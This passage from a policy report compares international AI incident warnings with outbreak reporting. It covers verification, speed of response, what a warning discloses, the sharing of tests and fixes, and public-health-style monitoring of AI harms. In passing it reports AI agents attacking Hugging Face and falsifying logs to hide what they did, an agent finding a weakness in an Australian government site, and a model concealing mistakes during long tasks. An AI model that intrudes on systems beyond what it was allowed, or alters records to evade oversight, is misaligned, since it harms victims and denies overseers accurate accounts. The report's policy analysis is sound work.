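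Governments and other companies could also make reporting more rewarding. They could offer a developer quick help from investigators, or the victim's records of an attack, which would show the developer what its agents did outside its network. Promising leniency to companies that report promptly would lower *T*. Aviation has a similar precedent. Gomez and colleagues note that international rules require near misses to be investigated without assigning blame.

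Australia's reaction shows what a developer might fear. The government set up a taskforce, started a forensic investigation and sought advice on whether anyone had committed an offence. But the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, complained in particular about how long OpenAI had taken to tell the government. If companies know that governments punish delay more severely than the incident itself, they have a reason to report early.

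A warning reaches a rival country only if a company decides to report an incident to its government and the government decides to pass the report on. If the company reported 60% of its incidents and the government passed on 60% of those reports, only 36% would reach the rival.

### How can anyone confirm it?

Several laboratories can test the same virus and compare their results, as three did when they isolated the SARS virus within days of each other. Victims of an AI incident can similarly confirm part of what happened. Hugging Face worked out that AI agents had attacked it, but not whose they were. On 15 September, Services Australia, with help from specialists who test security by simulating attacks, confirmed that its site had the weakness OpenAI had described.

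The developer holds the rest of the evidence. OpenAI told Services Australia that it had found no sign that the agent had reached patients' records, and the agency needed its own investigation to check that. Outsiders also cannot easily test Tencent's claim that the browsing came from its evaluations of other companies' models.

Intent is the hardest thing for rival states to confirm. According to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, the researcher Christopher LaRoche wrote that if AI agents got into sensitive American or Chinese infrastructure, it was unclear how one government would assure the other that this was not a deliberate attack. A truthful warning could look identical to a cover story, even if it included exact details of the intrusion, because an attacker would know them too.

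Records of what the developer had told the agent to do would be better evidence. A developer could send an independent body a daily digital fingerprint of its records, a short code that no longer matches if anyone edits the files. After an incident, the other government would at least know that nobody had edited the records since the fingerprint was sent. But the records may be wrong from the start. VOA, citing Reuters, reports that the agents that attacked Hugging Face falsified logs to hide what they had done. The developer would therefore have to keep the records somewhere the agents could not write to.

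An AI warning is harder to believe than an outbreak report because an AI system, unlike a virus, might have altered the records investigators rely on. Governments also seldom suspect that an outbreak is an attack, but they may suspect this of an AI incident. Sending an AI warning is therefore riskier, since a rival might read even an accurate message as an admission of an attack.

### How fast does it spread, and what can the receiver do?

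Covid-19 cases in Wuhan doubled about every four days, but an AI agent can do its damage in hours. If a government had taken the full 72 hours that the IHR's two standards allow, counted from the start of the attack on Hugging Face, it would have sent its warning on 14 July, the day after the attack ended. To be useful while an agent is still active, a warning would have to be due within a few hours.

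Unlike a health ministry facing a virus, a developer can usually stop its agents by shutting down the computers they run on. The most urgent message may therefore be one in which the victim asks the developer whether the agents are its own and tells it to stop them. This is more like a WHO verification request than a notification. Hugging Face had no obvious place to send such a question because it did not know which developer to ask. A contact point that forwarded the question to every large developer could have reached OpenAI days earlier.

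Unlike a disease, a flaw that several models share is in every copy from the day of release. Only the knowledge of how to exploit it spreads, so the warning has to reach the engineers before that knowledge reaches criminals.

Receivers can do more with an AI warning than with most outbreak reports. Services Australia was strengthening its systems by 14 September, three days after reading the email and before it had finished checking the weakness. By contrast, health authorities knew about the new influenza variant in 2025 but could not replace that winter's vaccine. Chan told VOA that a channel between the two powers would probably focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental AI attack that shuts down a hospital. Staff could disconnect the hospital's network within minutes of a call. Because receivers can act this quickly, an AI warning is easier to justify, even though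 the sender has less time.

The advantage is smaller for dangerous capabilities. If a government hears that a foreign model can attack power stations, it knows roughly what to protect, but not which weaknesses to repair or when an attack might come.

### What does the warning give away?

An outbreak report mainly reveals that a country has a disease, and the country loses trade and travel as a result. How much an AI warning reveals depends on its subject. A warning that an agent entered a particular system at a particular time reveals little about the technology, so in this respect it may be easier to send than an outbreak report. OpenAI's email to Services Australia outlined the weakness and offered a briefing and supporting evidence separately, which sensibly limits what an intercepted message would reveal.

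A warning about a flaw is riskier to share, because attackers could use the warning too. Software companies have dealt with this for years by telling the owner privately and publishing later. OpenAI's *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy*, which covers flaws that OpenAI finds in other organisations' software, sets no strict publication date. It allows publication, for example, with the owner's permission or when there is credible evidence that attackers are already using the flaw. This approach works when one owner can fix the software, but less well if the same flaw affects companies in two rival countries, because each may suspect the other of delaying in order to use the flaw.

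Warnings about capabilities are the hardest to send, because a competitor learns from them what is possible and roughly how far ahead the sender is. President Trump does not want to share the American lead with China. Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, said China is close enough to believe it can catch up, which complicates any cooperation. Triolo thought an incident channel could survive periods of tension, depending on how well the two sides protected sensitive information.

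### What could stand in for samples and vaccines?

A virus sample lets foreign scientists study the danger instead of relying on the sender's description. The closest equivalent Washington and Beijing have discussed is the exchange of testing practices that Bessent expects, according to The Straits Times. If an American developer found that its model concealed mistakes during long tasks, it could send the tasks and scoring rules to a Chinese laboratory, which could run them on its own models.

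Some tests would be too dangerous to share. A good test of whether a model can attack a power station contains realistic attacks, and a rival could use it to train a model to carry them out. Security officials would object to sending such a test. Developers might too, because their tests would reveal their concerns to competitors. Test methods for deception or disobedience are probably safer to exchange.

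A developer could also share records of an incident, or let foreign experts question the model on the company's own computers without giving them a copy. Records may contain customers' data and trade secrets, and supervised access lets competitors train their own models on the answers. American developers and the White House would probably resist giving a Chinese laboratory such access, and Chinese companies worried about their reputations might refuse it to Americans.

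The benefits could be fixes, security testing or tools that detect intruding agents. The country that supplies the evidence may not have an AI industry of its own. Australia's records of the Medicare incident could help OpenAI make its agents safer, just as Indonesia's viruses could help foreign companies make vaccines. An arrangement like the Pandemic Influenza Preparedness Framework could require any developer that receives such records to promise fixes or tools in return.

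Sharing benefits should be easier than it was with vaccines. Factories can make only a limited number of doses in the first months of a pandemic, but a software fix costs almost nothing to copy, so giving it to one country doesn't leave less for another. But running security tools takes money and skilled staff. Services Australia had a round-the-clock operations centre, which many poorer governments lack. A fix may also fail on a different company's model, and attackers can study it to find the original flaw.

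Companies that sell security tools would object to giving them away, and governments might worry that a rival would study a detection tool to learn how to evade it. China might also ask for something the United States does not want to give, such as advanced chips. Washington tightened restrictions on China's access to those chips days before the two presidents met in Shenzhen, and China threatened to retaliate, according to NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War*. If China shared incident records only in return for chips, the exchange would probably stop at the next round of restrictions.

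### Tracking AI harms like a disease

Some researchers have borrowed a different part of public health, the long-term monitoring of disease. The number of AI incidents in a database can rise because the systems have become more dangerous, because more people use them or because journalists have become more interested. If reports double while use triples, the risk per use has fallen by a third.

Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, try to separate these causes. They correct the counts for late reports, divide them by a measure of use and adjust for media attention. Experts then place each type of harm in one of six phases:

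1. no evidence that it has occurred;
2. rare;
3. expanding rapidly, with no effective controls;
4. endemic and uncontrolled, meaning that it persists at a high level;
5. endemic, but with controls that reduce it;
6. rare because the controls work.

A regulator could respond differently in each phase, for instance by watching a harm closely while it is rare and requiring companies to report it once it is expanding.

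The researchers tried the method on self-driving cars and deepfake fraud. They found 75 incidents involving self-driving cars from July 2014 to February 2025. They could divide these by the distance driven because California requires companies testing such cars to report their mileage. The companies must also report collisions, so the researchers could check their media-based data against official records. They had no figure for deepfake use, so they estimated it from the number of people who had bookmarked eight popular deepfake programs on GitHub, a site for sharing code, giving older bookmarks less weight. A bookmark shows interest in a program, but that interest may have little to do with fraud.

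Abraham and colleagues concluded that statistical models alone could not identify the phase, and that an expert panel should decide with the models' help. Such panels would need to be careful, because the public wants clear verdicts. The AI Incident Database claimed in a blog post that deepfake fraud was "now a default business model", and four days later a *Guardian* headline attributed a similar claim to a study.

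This kind of monitoring cannot replace urgent warnings. Incidents involving self-driving cars took an average of 170 days to enter the data, about twice as long as OpenAI took to tell Australia. The database also depends on media reports, so it misses minor events and anything a company keeps secret. Monitoring could still show which types of incident are becoming more common, and so which belong on a list of events that countries must always report.

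Only the developers know how often they run their AI agents. OpenAI published six cases of misbehaviour in September and warned that they did not show how common it was. Developers would also have to count the same things for their rates to be comparable. According to Gomez and colleagues, Anthropic studied 1.5 million conversations with its chatbot Claude and found a severe potential for "disempowerment" in fewer than 1 in 1,000. They say this category overlaps with the mental health risks that OpenAI estimates for 0.07% of ChatGPT users. The two figures are not directly comparable because OpenAI counts users in a week and Anthropic counts conversations.
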